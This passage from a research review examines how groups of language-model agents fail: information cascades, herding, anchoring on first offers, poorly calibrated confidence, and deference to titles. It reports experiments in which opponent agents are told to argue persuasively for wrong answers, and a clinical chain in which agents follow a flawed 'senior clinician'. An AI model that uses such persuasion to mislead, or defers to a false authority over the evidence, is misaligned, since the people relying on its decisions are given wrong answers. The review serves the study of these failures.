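The third agent should buy even if its own signal is unfavourable. It would also buy with a favourable signal, so its choice reveals nothing about which signal it received. The fourth agent knows this and faces the same calculation, as does every agent after it, so the group is in an information cascade from the third agent onwards.

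Double counting drove up the estimates in the constructed investment case, but the agents here don't double count. The hundredth agent ignores the 97 purchases after the second, and its estimate is still 57% even if its own signal is unfavourable. Teaching agents to discount repeated evidence would make them less overconfident but would not stop them from following the cascade.

The chance that a cascade is wrong follows from the same numbers. If the investment is good, the first two agents both buy with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595 and both refuse with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. In the remaining 21% of cases they choose differently, their choices cancel out, and the third agent starts afresh. The probability that the group eventually ends in the wrong cascade is therefore

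0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595) = 24.7%.

By symmetry, the figure is the same for a bad investment. The figure falls to 15.5% if agents facing a tie follow their own signals instead of tossing a coin. With coin tosses, even an endless line of agents settles on the right choice 75% of the time, barely better than one agent's 70%. A majority of 25 secret votes based on the same signals would be right about 98% of the time.

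Letting agents see each other's signals fixes the problem in this model, because enough contrary evidence eventually outweighs misleading early signals. Another possible remedy, based on Banerjee's model, is to stop the first few people from seeing what anyone else chose, so that their choices give later agents several independent pieces of evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues emphasise that cascades are also fragile. If everyone in the example learned of one more unfavourable signal, the 57% would fall to 36%, and agents with unfavourable signals of their own would stop buying.

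Repeated rounds are a poor substitute for sharing evidence. *Rational groupthink* analyses rational agents who keep receiving new private signals and can see each other's actions but not signals. When the signals are normally distributed, a group of any size learns more slowly than four agents who see each other's signals directly. Most debates between language models fall between these two cases, since agents give reasons as well as verdicts. A running vote count, or a chain that passes on only a rating, is closer to the case where agents see only actions.

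### Herding among language models

*Steering the Herd* (2025) finds that language models overreact to private signals that contradict their existing belief, so it takes a stronger public opinion to draw them into a cascade. This suggests that they might be less prone to cascades than the perfectly rational agents in these theories.

But in a much larger experiment, most models herded more than people did. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted a well-known study of music downloads. Agents saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, one population of 1,440 agents chose without information about other agents. Another sixteen populations of 720 agents each saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. Eight of these populations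 saw the titles in random order, and the other eight saw the most recommended songs first.

The early agents had a lasting influence. When songs were ranked by popularity, the first 30 agents' recommendations were a better predictor of the remaining 690 agents' recommendations than the songs' appeal to agents choosing independently. This held for all 13 models, and for 12 of them when songs were in random order. Parallel populations of the same model also developed different favourites, although independent agents' choices were very stable. In the human data, later choices moved closer to the songs' independent appeal, but the language-model populations were less able to correct themselves.

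The human comparison is only approximate, because people in the original study listened to songs while the agents read lyrics. The models also differed greatly. Reasoning models herded less than others, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when songs were ranked by popularity. Models that scored higher on a broad capability index generally herded less. The agents couldn't exchange arguments, so the results apply most directly to systems in which agents see each other's ratings or votes.

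### Debates that begin with disagreement

The opening answers can determine the result of a debate even when all the agents answer at the same time. Batra and colleagues examined groups that began with a 2-to-1 split and became unanimous within three rounds. These groups settled on the initial majority's answer in 76% of cases with Qwen, 73% with Llama and 83% with Gemma.

Despite these figures, the majority's pull is modest, at least in groups that reach agreement. If each group had adopted a random member's opening answer, it would have ended on the majority's answer 67% of the time, and Llama's margin of error extends down to that rate.

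Debate had a much larger effect on whether the agents agreed. Groups that began split 2 to 1 became unanimous two to three times as often when they debated as when the agents reflected alone. In a longer run on 600 of the questions, about 94% to 99% of the initially divided groups that debated were unanimous by round twelve, compared with about 36% of those whose agents reflected alone.

This agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right. Unanimous Qwen and Gemma groups had followed the initial majority about equally often whether they ended right or wrong. Unanimous Llama groups had followed it in 80% of cases when they ended wrong and 64% when they ended right. When the initial majority was wrong, Qwen and Llama groups ended unanimously on its answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% and 43% without communication. In these cases, the debate amplified an error that most members had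 already made.

Debate still improved accuracy over a vote on the opening answers, by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen and Gemma and an inconclusive 0.5 for Llama. But the share of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer was 3.1 to 7.4 points higher after debate than under reflection. By the formula Kohli used for the nine judges, three agents that had debated a question they initially disagreed on for twelve rounds were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 under reflection. These were small models debating copies of themselves, so larger or mixed groups might remain more independent.

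### Early luck in repeated decisions

Early events can still dominate a group's later choices when its members share all their evidence. In *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, Gao and Bai (2025) set up a task in which ten managers repeatedly chose which of ten groups of candidates to hire from. After each choice, a manager learned whether the hire had succeeded. Some managers saw only their own results, while others saw all of everyone's choices and results. Gao and Bai ran the task with simulated managers who followed Bayes' rule, with GPT-4o agents and with 2,000 people in an online game.

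When one group of candidates was better, sharing helped managers find it and raised total rewards by 2.1% for the Bayesian managers, 4.75% for GPT-4o and 17% for people. When all ten groups were equally good, sharing did not raise rewards for the Bayesian managers or the people, and hiring became concentrated in all three experiments. GPT-4o agents that shared results made about 80% of their hires from a single group, while agents that learned alone made 5% to 15% of their hires from each group. In more than 78% of the human trials with sharing, one group received over half of the final-round hires.

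The cause is early luck. If the first few hires from one group happen to succeed, all ten managers learn about it and hire from that group again. They stop trying the others, so a group with an unlucky start gets few chances to show that it is just as good. Seeing other agents' evidence would solve the problem in a cascade, but these managers already see it, and their choices determine what further evidence they collect.

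A later version, *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, adds hiring professionals and finds the same pattern. The GPT-4o result is weaker evidence about current agents, because the model is old and received program-generated summaries of the results. But the mechanism doesn't depend on a particular model. An investment committee that learns only about the sectors it buys into could get stuck in the same way, though a group that makes one isolated decision could not.

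### First offers in negotiation

In a negotiation, the first opinion is usually a number, and it can affect the final price even when both sides know it is only an opening offer. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) describes GPT-4o agents bargaining over the rent for an apartment. The seller hoped to get $2,550 and the buyer hoped to pay $1,530. In one example, they settled on $2,150 when the seller opened at $2,550, and on $2,400 when the seller opened at $2,850. Raising the opening offer by $300 therefore raised the final price by $250. In 32 of 50 selected cases, the buyer was more satisfied after the higher opening offer, despite generally paying more. When o1, a reasoning model, replaced GPT-4o as the buyer, it got a lower price in 35 of 50 cases.

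*LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) reports the same effect for a camera: final prices were higher when the seller opened at $550 than at $520. The average price was lower still when the buyer made the first offer. Some agents use this advantage poorly. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) describes buyers that made an offer and then made lower ones, especially buyers running on small models such as GPT-4o mini. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), any price from $225,000 to $235,000 was acceptable to both sides. When agents could exchange only numbers, even the more assertive sellers opened at no more than $228,000, conceding most of the range before bargaining began. People opened closer to the middle and settled around $230,000.

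Some terms of a contract also follow the opening offer more closely than others. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) covers 2,160 supply-chain negotiations, half of which the buyer opened. In those, the opening payment terms were strongly correlated with the final ones, while the opening quantities were only moderately correlated. Both correlations were weaker when the seller opened. These correlations don't prove that the opening offers caused the outcomes, because how highly a buyer values the goods may affect both its opening offer and the terms it accepts.

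Knowing the other side's limit may matter as much as the opening number. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a supplier and a purchaser bargain for up to ten rounds, with the supplier always making the first offer. What the supplier knew ranged from only its own costs, through hints that the purchaser was in a hurry, to the purchaser's maximum price. The supplier's share of the gap between its cost and that maximum peaked at 56% in one setting and 68% in another, both times when it knew the maximum. In the second setting, the cost was 70 and the maximum was 150, so a 68% share means a price of about 124.

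The researchers attribute these peaks to suppliers using their knowledge to open higher and concede less. But more knowledge did not always help the supplier. A vague hint slightly lowered its share in one setting and raised it in the other. When the supplier knew for certain that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no alternative, the two almost never reached agreement in the second setting. Each condition had only about three runs, so these differences may be due to chance. The supplier also always spoke first, so the experiment can't show how much of its advantage came from doing so.

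## Signals of confidence

In the constructed investment decision, A's opening remark did so much damage partly because A turned a 55% estimate into a firm "buy". A *confidence signal* is anything that tells listeners how sure a speaker is, such as a stated percentage, a firm tone or a long argument. People tend to assume that confident speakers are better informed, which psychologists call the *confidence heuristic*. This is sensible when the people who know more also sound surer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people made better joint decisions when they could tell each other how uncertain they were.

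Human listeners notice tone of voice and facial expressions as well as words. Agents that exchange text have only words and numbers, so trusting confident speakers helps them only if speakers express more confidence when they are right than when they are wrong.

### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

The simplest way to measure an agent's confidence is to prompt it to reason, choose an answer and then rate its certainty from 0 to 100. The model generates this number the same way it generates other text, so the number may have little to do with how often the model is right. *Calibration* is the match between stated certainty and accuracy. When a well-calibrated agent says it is 80% sure, it is right about 80% of the time.

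Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, asked five copies of GPT-4o, now an old model, 4,900 multiple-choice questions. Before any discussion, the copies gave an average confidence of 99.45% when right and 97.20% when wrong. They were right 75% of the time but gave an average confidence of 98.9%, overstating their accuracy by about 24 percentage points.

Hao and colleagues did not use these numbers to weight votes, but a short calculation shows how little that would achieve. Suppose two agents give the right answer, three agree on a wrong one, and each states the average confidence for its kind of answer. The weighted votes are

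2 × 0.9945 = 1.989 for the right answer and 3 × 0.9720 = 2.916 for the wrong one.

The wrong answer still wins easily. These weights could overturn a one-vote majority only in a group of at least 89 agents, where 44 right votes would count for 43.758 and 45 wrong ones for 43.740. In a group of five, average weights like these can only break ties.

Software can also measure a model's confidence by the probability the model assigned to its answer. In the same experiment, this probability averaged 91.7% for right answers and 87.1% for wrong ones. The gap is wider, but a vote weighted by it would still need 41 agents to overturn a one-vote majority.

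GPT-4o's stated confidence also varied more among wrong answers, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points compared with 2.2 for right ones, so unusually low figures were probably more common among the wrong answers. A program with data on GPT-4o's usual confidence levels could therefore treat "80% sure" as a warning, while an agent that took the figure at face value would interpret it as fairly high confidence.

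### Confidence rises during debate

A debate gives agents new arguments, so a sensible debater should sometimes become less sure of winning. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, tested whether this happens. They ran 60 debates on six policy motions between pairs drawn from ten models, with each model assigned a side. Both debaters wrote an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech, and after each one they privately rated their chance of winning. By the last rating, each had read its opponent's first two speeches.

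One side wins each debate, so calibrated confidence ratings must average 50% across the two sides, whatever each debater knows about the other's arguments. The actual average was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the final ones. In 61.7% of debates, both sides ended with ratings of 75% or higher.

The researchers then had each model debate a copy of itself, which removed any difference in ability.

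| Debate | Average after opening | Average after final speech |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Copies, told that the opponent is equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Copies, told that the chance of winning is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Copies, each shown the other's rating | 63.5% | 74.2% |

Telling the models the odds removed their initial overconfidence, but their confidence ratings still rose. Showing each side the other's ratings made almost no difference. Agents became more confident even when they could see that an equally capable opponent also expected to win.

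People are overconfident in debates too. Prasad and Nguyen cite college debaters who gave themselves a 65% chance of winning on average. But the debaters' ratings varied much more than the models' did, with a standard deviation of 35 points compared with about 8 for the models' opening ratings in debates between different models. When ratings are all high and close together, a listener has little basis for choosing between speakers.

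The study tested models available in early 2025 and found no sign that reasoning models or larger models were less overconfident. Newer models may differ. The models also had to defend an assigned side while rating their chance of winning, unlike agents in most group decisions. An agent free to change its mind may not become surer in the same way. But some organisations do assign sides, for example by having one agent argue for an investment and another argue against it. A chair that asks both agents how sure they are should expect both to report high confidence.

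### How listeners respond to assertions and arguments

A speaker can convey confidence without giving a number. Hao and colleagues tested several ways of presenting a wrong answer. They gave a model a question, told it that its previous answer had been the correct one, and showed it one other agent's wrong answer. That answer appeared alone, with a claim that it was correct, with text that sounded like reasoning but didn't address the question (such as "there is no clear reason to exclude it"), or with a plausible wrong argument. The table shows how often each model switched to the wrong answer.

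| The other agent's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| With a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| With irrelevant reasoning | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| With a plausible wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

A bare claim of correctness had almost no effect on GPT-4o but made Qwen switch answers much more often. Irrelevant text made GPT-4o more likely to switch and DeepSeek less likely, perhaps because DeepSeek recognised it as irrelevant. The effect on GPT-4o is uncertain, since the text added only about two points in two other versions of the experiment. A plausible but wrong argument was the most persuasive message for all three models.

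The rates are too high to apply to ordinary debates. The researchers chose 500 cases from questions on which GPT-4o had seemed likely to give way, and in about half of them the "previous answer" was not the one GPT-4o had given. The comparisons between messages are more informative, though the more persuasive messages were also longer.

An agent's confidence in its own answer also affects whether it gives in to others. Hao and colleagues took 14,055 cases in which GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus had both answered correctly, then showed the models three anonymous agents supporting the same wrong answer and one supporting the right one. GPT-4o abandoned 5.1% of its right answers and Qwen 2.9%. The models had been less confident in the answers they abandoned, by 1.3 standard deviations for GPT-4o and 1.8 for Qwen. If the same is true of wrong answers, which this test did not cover, overconfident agents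 will be harder to correct.

### Argument length, style and quality, and the number of opponents

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most systematic test of these influences. One agent, the representative, reads the answers and reasons of five peers and makes the final decision. The researchers instructed some of the peers, called opponents, to argue for a particular wrong answer. The other peers try to answer correctly. The questions cover academic subjects, the use of software tools and social bias.

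The number of opponents had the largest effect. The next table shows the representative's accuracy on science and technology questions, and on questions about race or ethnicity where the text doesn't settle who did something, so the right answer is "unknown". All opponents ran on GPT-4o.

| Opponents among five peers | GPT-4o, science and technology | GPT-4o, "unknown" questions | o4-mini, "unknown" questions |
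|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| 2 | 47.8% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| 3 | 41.2% | 88.2% | 66.8% |
| 4 | 29.3% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| 5 | 19.5% | 23.7% | 27.8% |

Helpful peers raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the science questions from 46.8% alone to 53.8%. Two opponents removed most of that gain, and three lowered accuracy below what the model achieved alone. On the "unknown" questions, accuracy barely changed until the opponents were a majority. The reasoning model o4-mini was no more resistant to opponents, and with three of them it did worse than GPT-4o.

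Part of this collapse may come from the representative's instructions. In one version, it was told to "synthesize the collective input of all agents", and in every version it was told to base its choice on the other agents' responses. A representative that follows the majority is therefore doing roughly what it was told. The experiment still applies to real systems with a chair, because designers give chairs similar instructions, but it doesn't show that an agent told to judge for itself would defer to the majority as often.

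To test what they call perceived expertise, Ko and colleagues changed which models the opponents ran on. The representative saw only numbered responses, so any effect had to come from the arguments themselves. (Labels such as "expert" or "senior analyst" work differently and are a matter of deference to authority.) With Qwen2.5 7B as the representative and three opponents, replacing opponents of the same size with the larger 14B model lowered accuracy

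- from 75.0% to 69.7% on the social bias questions,
- from 29.9% to 22.6% on the academic questions, and
- from 46.4% to 28.0% on whether a request required a tool.

When the 14B model was the representative, smaller opponents did less harm. Its accuracy on the tool question was 8.8% against three opponents of its own size and 39.0% against three smaller ones. But a more capable model is not always more persuasive. On the academic questions, the 14B opponents misled the 7B representative slightly more than GPT-4o did. The researchers suggest that arguments in the style of a model's own family are more likely to sway it.

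Longer arguments also misled the representative, but usually only a little. A single opponent gave reasons ranging from one sentence to three paragraphs, while the four honest peers gave one sentence each. On the academic and tool questions, accuracy fell by less than three percentage points between the shortest and longest arguments. The largest drops came when the 14B representative answered social bias questions whose text contained enough information to determine the answer. As the opponent's argument on these questions grew from roughly 55 words to 250, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 71.9% on gender and from 91.4% to 81.2% on race or ethnicity.

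In one example, a passage describes a man receiving counselling at a crisis centre and a woman there, an experienced therapist, "who was able to help". Several peers said briefly that the woman was providing the counselling. The opponent wrote five sentences on why the passage didn't say enough, and the representative adopted that view. The experiment can't show whether the representative took length as a sign of knowledge or was persuaded by reasons that a longer argument has room for.

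Style had the least consistent effect. Ko and colleagues told three opponents to stress their credibility, use logic and evidence, or appeal to emotion. None of these styles made opponents more persuasive to the 7B representative, and some slightly raised its accuracy. But appeals to credibility and logic lowered the 14B representative's accuracy in every academic category, and all three styles lowered it on the "unknown" questions, by up to seven points. The styles had no effect on bias questions that the text answered.

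All the opponents were instructed to persuade, so the comparison group for these styles was already assertive. One prompt asked for an argument that sounds "confident, logical, and impossible to doubt". The results therefore show what a particular style adds to a confident argument, but not how much a confident tone achieves by itself.

### How doubts disappear when agents repeat a claim

An agent may state its doubts honestly, but many procedures don't pass them on. Hao and colleagues' agents rated their confidence, but the prompts for the next round contained only the other agents' answers, with or without their reasoning. Ko and colleagues told the representative to give its final answer without explaining it, so someone who sees only that answer can't tell whether the five peers agreed or split three to two.

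Agents can also lose doubts when they restate a claim in their own words. Zhu and colleagues give an example in which five agents decide the phase of a moon that sets at noon. All five rate their confidence in their first answers at 2 or 3 out of 10. One agent then switches from "full moon" to "third quarter" after reading the argument of a peer that had rated its confidence in "third quarter" at 2. The agent rates its own confidence in the new answer at 8.

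The new answer is right, but nothing in the discussion justified the jump in confidence. The agent wrote that a full moon "is still a possibility", so its explanation was more cautious than its confidence score. Agents in this procedure see only the previous round's responses, so in the next round they will see the 8 but not the earlier 2.

Small rewordings can add up in a chain of agents. Suppose the first agent estimates a 60% chance that a company can carry its debt and writes that the company "appears able" to do so. The second agent turns this into a rating of "low risk", and the third treats it as certain that the company can carry the debt. Suppose also that the investment succeeds only if the company can do so, and that the stakes are the same as in the earlier investment case. At a 60% chance, the investment breaks even on average, but the third agent expects a profit of $4m.

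### When weighting by confidence improves a debate

Sharing confidence scores can help a group if the scores are informative. Zhu and colleagues prove a theorem about this, building on a model of debate by Choi and colleagues (2025). In that model, each agent keeps a running count for every possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer equals that answer's share of the total. After each round, the agent adds one to the count of every answer it read, including its own.

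Debate of this kind doesn't improve accuracy on average. If each agent is right with probability *p*, then on average a share *p* of the new counts also goes to the right answer, so the expected share stays at *p*. This makes the share a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value.

In the weighted version, an agent that reads an answer stated with confidence 0.8 adds 0.8 to its count. Let *S* be the agent's total count before the round, Δ the total confidence it reads, and *q* the share of that confidence behind the right answer. The agent's new probability of being right is

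*p*′ = (*S* × *p* + Δ × *q*) / (*S* + Δ).

This is a weighted average of *p* and *q*, so *p* rises whenever *q* is larger. The theorem states that expected accuracy never falls from one round to the next, and sometimes rises, under these assumptions:

- All agents are identical, hold the same beliefs and read every answer.
- They update by adding up confidence as described.
- In every round, agents are on average at least as confident when they are right as when they are wrong, and sometimes more so.

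For example, suppose each agent starts with a count of 6 for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one, so it is right 60% of the time. In a typical round of five answers, three are right and two are wrong.

| Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Added to right and wrong counts | New probability of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.4 and 1.0 | 62.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 and 1.6 | 60.0% |
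| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 and 1.6 | 57.3% |
| 0.9945 | 0.9720 | 2.98 and 1.94 | 60.2% |

If confidence is unrelated to correctness, weighting by confidence does not help. If agents are more confident when they are wrong, it lowers accuracy in each round where that remains true. GPT-4o's averages from Hao and colleagues, used in the last row, satisfy the theorem's condition, but the benefit is only a fifth of a percentage point. Rising confidence during a debate could shrink the benefit further, because if all agents' confidence approaches 100%, their weights are nearly equal.

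The proof needs a slightly stronger condition than the paper gives, because it wrongly equates the average of a ratio with the ratio of two averages. Suppose two agents read only each other's answers, and each starts with a count of 1 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one. When right, they state a confidence of 0.1 or 1 with equal probability, which averages 0.55. When wrong, they always state 0.5. Average confidence is higher for right answers, but each agent's expected accuracy falls from 50% to 49.8%. The theorem holds if agents choose their answers and confidence independently in each round and, for every confidence level, right answers are at least as likely as wrong ones to be stated with that much confidence or more.

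The result also concerns each agent's expected accuracy, not the group's accuracy. Five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time reach 68% by majority vote before any debate. An increase in each agent's accuracy from 60% to 62.7% doesn't show that voting after a debate would beat 68%.

Zhu and colleagues therefore tested the idea in practice by training two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to state better-calibrated confidence. On difficult questions, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 22 percentage points to 15 for Qwen and from 26 to 17 for Llama. They then trained the models to use each other's confidence ratings. Five copies of a model debated for five rounds on six sets of questions. Their accuracy ranged from 0.1 points lower to 6.2 points higher than that of a majority vote among untrained copies.

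Some of this gain came simply from training the models to combine answers. The paper also compares models trained with and without the reward for calibrated confidence, both starting from a deliberately varied set of first answers. The confidence reward changed accuracy by between −0.1 and +5.2 points, typically about one point. This modest benefit required training that most operators of commercial models can't do.

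### Combining agents' confidence scores

A program can instead collect the agents' confidence scores and combine them outside the conversation. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) tested this with 30 pairings of small and medium-sized open models, six for each of five sets of questions. For each pairing, the program first uses questions with known answers to learn how often each model is right at each level of confidence, and corrects the scores accordingly. The two agents then debate for one round. An agent's revised answer replaces its original one only if its confidence has risen by more than a threshold, which the program also learns from examples.

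The program then adds the two agents' log-odds. If they agree on an answer with corrected confidences of 80% and 70%, their odds are 4 and 7/3. If their evidence were independent, the combined odds would be the product, 9.33, or 90%. But agents that have just read each other's reasoning are not independent, so the program multiplies the combined log-odds by a discount. The best discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. In the example, a discount of 0.65 gives odds of 9.33^0.65 = 4.27, or 81%, which is one percentage point above the first agent's confidence alone.

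When the two agents disagree, the program chooses the more confident agent's answer and subtracts the other agent's log-odds from that agent's. With the same figures, the program's confidence in the chosen answer is 63% before the discount and 59% after. An operator could send such cases to a person.

The combined scores were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. To measure this, the researchers discarded the least confident answers step by step and averaged the accuracy of those that remained. On this measure, the method's median advantage over debating only when the agents disagreed was about two percentage points. The discount also reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 10.0 to 5.5 points when the program read confidence from the model's probabilities, and from 11.2 to 6.3 when it asked the model to state it.

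The main gain was in knowing which answers to trust, and the answers themselves improved much less. Average scores on the five question sets ranged from about one point lower to three points higher than those of the better model in each pair working alone.

Elahi and colleagues also tested ConfMAD, an earlier method in which agents see each other's confidence during the debate. It scored below the better single model on four of the five question sets and within one point of ordinary debate on all five, so sharing confidence made little difference. DebUnc, another debate method that uses confidence, lost 20 points on one set of yes-or-no questions.

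This suggests that confidence is more useful to a program that has checked each agent's record than to other agents in the conversation. The newest models may use information about reliability better, since Shao and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed reports almost perfectly when the prompt stated each report's reliability. Someone still has to supply accurate figures. A fund could calculate them from hundreds of its agents' past forecasts and their outcomes, but it would have no such record for a new kind of investment.

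## Deference to apparent authority

Listeners also judge a statement by who makes it. *Deference* means adopting another agent's view because of who that agent is, beyond what its evidence supports. The opponents in Ko and colleagues' study had no labels, but designers often give an agent an expert label, a job title, control over another agent's staffing or performance review, or the role of chair with the final say. Assigning this authority often takes only a few words in a prompt, and the same model may play both the senior analyst and the intern.

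A title can change the outcome of the constructed investment decision. Suppose the prompt calls A the chief investment officer, and the others assume that someone with that title says "buy" for 80% of good investments and 20% of bad ones. A's "buy" then multiplies their odds that the investment is good by 0.8/0.2, or 4. B moves to 80%, C to 77% and D to 68%, so A's "buy" alone is enough to make all three buy. When the others only doubled their odds once, D refused. A's evidence is the same in both cases and supports only a 55% chance that the investment is good.

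### Expert labels

Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, measured how much an expert label adds to the influence of an otherwise identical statement. They gave five models 1,989 yes-or-no questions from medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. After a model answered, they told it that another assistant had given the opposite answer, without giving reasons. They left this assistant anonymous or described it as "specialized in the domain". GPT-4o mini abandoned 10.0% of its right answers when the assistant was anonymous and 16.9% when it was called a specialist.

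A change from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing what other agents said is a *harmful flip*. But agents also correct mistakes, so counting flips doesn't show whether listening pays. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *h* the share of right answers that the agent abandons and *b* the share of wrong answers that it corrects. On yes-or-no questions, accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*)*b* − *ah*,

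so revising helps only if *b*/*h* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). An agent that starts at 90% must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. If it corrects 20% of its wrong answers and abandons 5% of its right ones, accuracy still falls by 2.5 points, because it has so many more right answers to lose.

All five models became less accurate after the specialist disagreed, by 1.9 to 16.1 points. Part of this drop came from the disagreement itself, so the next table compares the specialist with the anonymous assistant to isolate the effect of the label.

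| Model | Extra answers changed (points) | Effect on accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +6.9 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +5.2 | −3.8 |
| Mistral 7B | +5.0 | −0.9 (uncertain) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.6 | +0.3 (uncertain) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.9 | +2.4 |

The label therefore made most of the models change more answers, but it clearly hurt only two of them.

In a stricter test, both assistants gave the same two-sentence argument, and the prompts differed only in how they described the source. The label made GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash change their answers 4.4 to 5.6 points more often. For four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, the average increase was 2.0 points. Of the five original and four newer models, only Claude Opus 4.8 was selective enough to avoid losing accuracy when a specialist disagreed.

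Other experiments give conflicting results on how much a source's expertise matters. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three small models medical questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. The models followed a hint more often when its supposed source was more expert. By contrast, *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) finds that models agreed with users' wrong opinions whatever expertise the users claimed. The literature review in *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) also describes the evidence as conflicting, and adds that the newest models yield less when challenged. The type of source may explain some of the conflict. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that human experts influence models more than other language models do, in experiments that separated the source's authority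 from its accuracy.

*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) finds that several authorities making the same wrong claim mislead models more than a single authority does. Moving the claim from the start of the prompt to the end, without changing the text, raised the rate of deference by up to 9.9 points.

In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), a model conformed to a wrong majority 13.3% of the time when the agents had no labels. The rate rose to 23.5% when the majority had a safety credential and fell to about 3% when it visibly lacked one. Conformity was highest, at 35.8%, when a credentialed majority was wrong and a single agent without the credential gave the right answer. Adding a dissenter with a junior label could therefore make a panel worse.

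### Agents in authority hold firm

These experiments showed a model a single message. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Belief in Authority*, let two agents talk for 12 turns about which of two texts was better. The first speaker was an ordinary agent called "General Public". The second had one of nine roles, which the researchers sorted into three kinds of authority:

- formal position (judge, foreman, management),
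- personal respect (supervisor, leader, mentor), and
- expertise (specialist, expert, attorney).

The researchers recorded the authority's preference after its first remark and checked how often the ordinary agent shared it at turns 1, 4, 8 and 12. Agreement usually rose by turn 4 and then changed little. With GPT-4o on one of the two sets of texts, it rose by 2 or 3 percentage points for formal position and by 7 or 8 for expertise and respect. Choi and colleagues conclude that expertise and respect influence agents more than formal position does. The results for the other model, DeepSeek R1, show no clear difference, perhaps because agreement was already close to 100%.

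A second experiment suggests how the authorities prevail. Choi and colleagues took conversations between two ordinary agents and changed only the second agent's label. GPT-4o's two ordinary agents had initially preferred the same text 91% of the time. This fell to 54% when the second was labelled a judge and 74% when it was labelled a mentor. An ordinary second speaker tends to go along with the first, while one with a title is more likely to keep its own view. The researchers therefore attribute the authority's influence both to its holding its position and to the ordinary agent compromising too readily.

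This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is uneven. DeepSeek R1's initial agreement fell much less on the same texts, from 94% to between 80% and 88%, and did not fall consistently on the other set. GPT-4o's authorities also often scored the two texts equally. The ordinary agent moved towards an authority only when that authority favoured one text, so these ties can make the agent look independent. The researchers deliberately chose a task with no right answer, so their results can't show whether deferring was a mistake.

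### A senior clinician with a flawed plan

Huang and colleagues tested deference where there was a right answer. Their five agents handle a patient's case in sequence, each speaking once:

1. The first agent adds objective risk scores to the patient's record.
2. The second applies current clinical guidelines and recommends plan A, which the experiment treats as correct.
3. The third plays a senior clinician. Its prompt makes it favour common diagnoses and discount "paper data", and it recommends plan B, which seems safe but is wrong.
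4. The fourth checks for allergies, treatments that would be dangerous for this patient, and dosing errors.
5. The fifth issues the final treatment plan.

In one configuration, the prompts for the fourth and fifth agents didn't mention the clinician's standing. In the other, they described the clinician as highly experienced but also noted that authorities may be wrong. The final plan was wrong in 0 of 10 runs in the first configuration and 10 of 10 in the second. The fourth and fifth agents both switched from plan A to plan B. This is an amplified error that began with the clinician.

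The twenty runs are enough to show that the cue mattered in this setup, because a split this extreme would occur only about once in 90,000 experiments if the cue made no difference. But a sample this small can't establish that the failure is "deterministic", as Huang and colleagues call it. A group that follows the clinician 90% of the time would still make ten errors in ten runs about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Standard 95% confidence intervals include error rates as low as 69% with the cue and as high as 31% without it.

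The result comes from one chain of roles, one kind of flawed adviser and one way of describing its experience, so more runs of the same setup would narrow these ranges but would not show how other groups behave. The cue also changed two agents' prompts at once, so the fifth agent may have deferred to the clinician or may have trusted the fourth agent's check. The experiment also cannot show whether the warning about authorities helped, because it appeared only alongside the praise.

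### Titles and power in a company

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, ran a larger test in a simulated company. The company has resolved a 47-minute outage of its payment system, caused by an internal change that cut the number of database connections from 200 to 20. A reporter wrongly blames an outside vendor. A reviewer agent then writes down a private opinion, may consult up to two records, writes down its opinion again and publishes an official finding. The records can settle who caused the outage, because the company's own errors began about two minutes before the vendor's.

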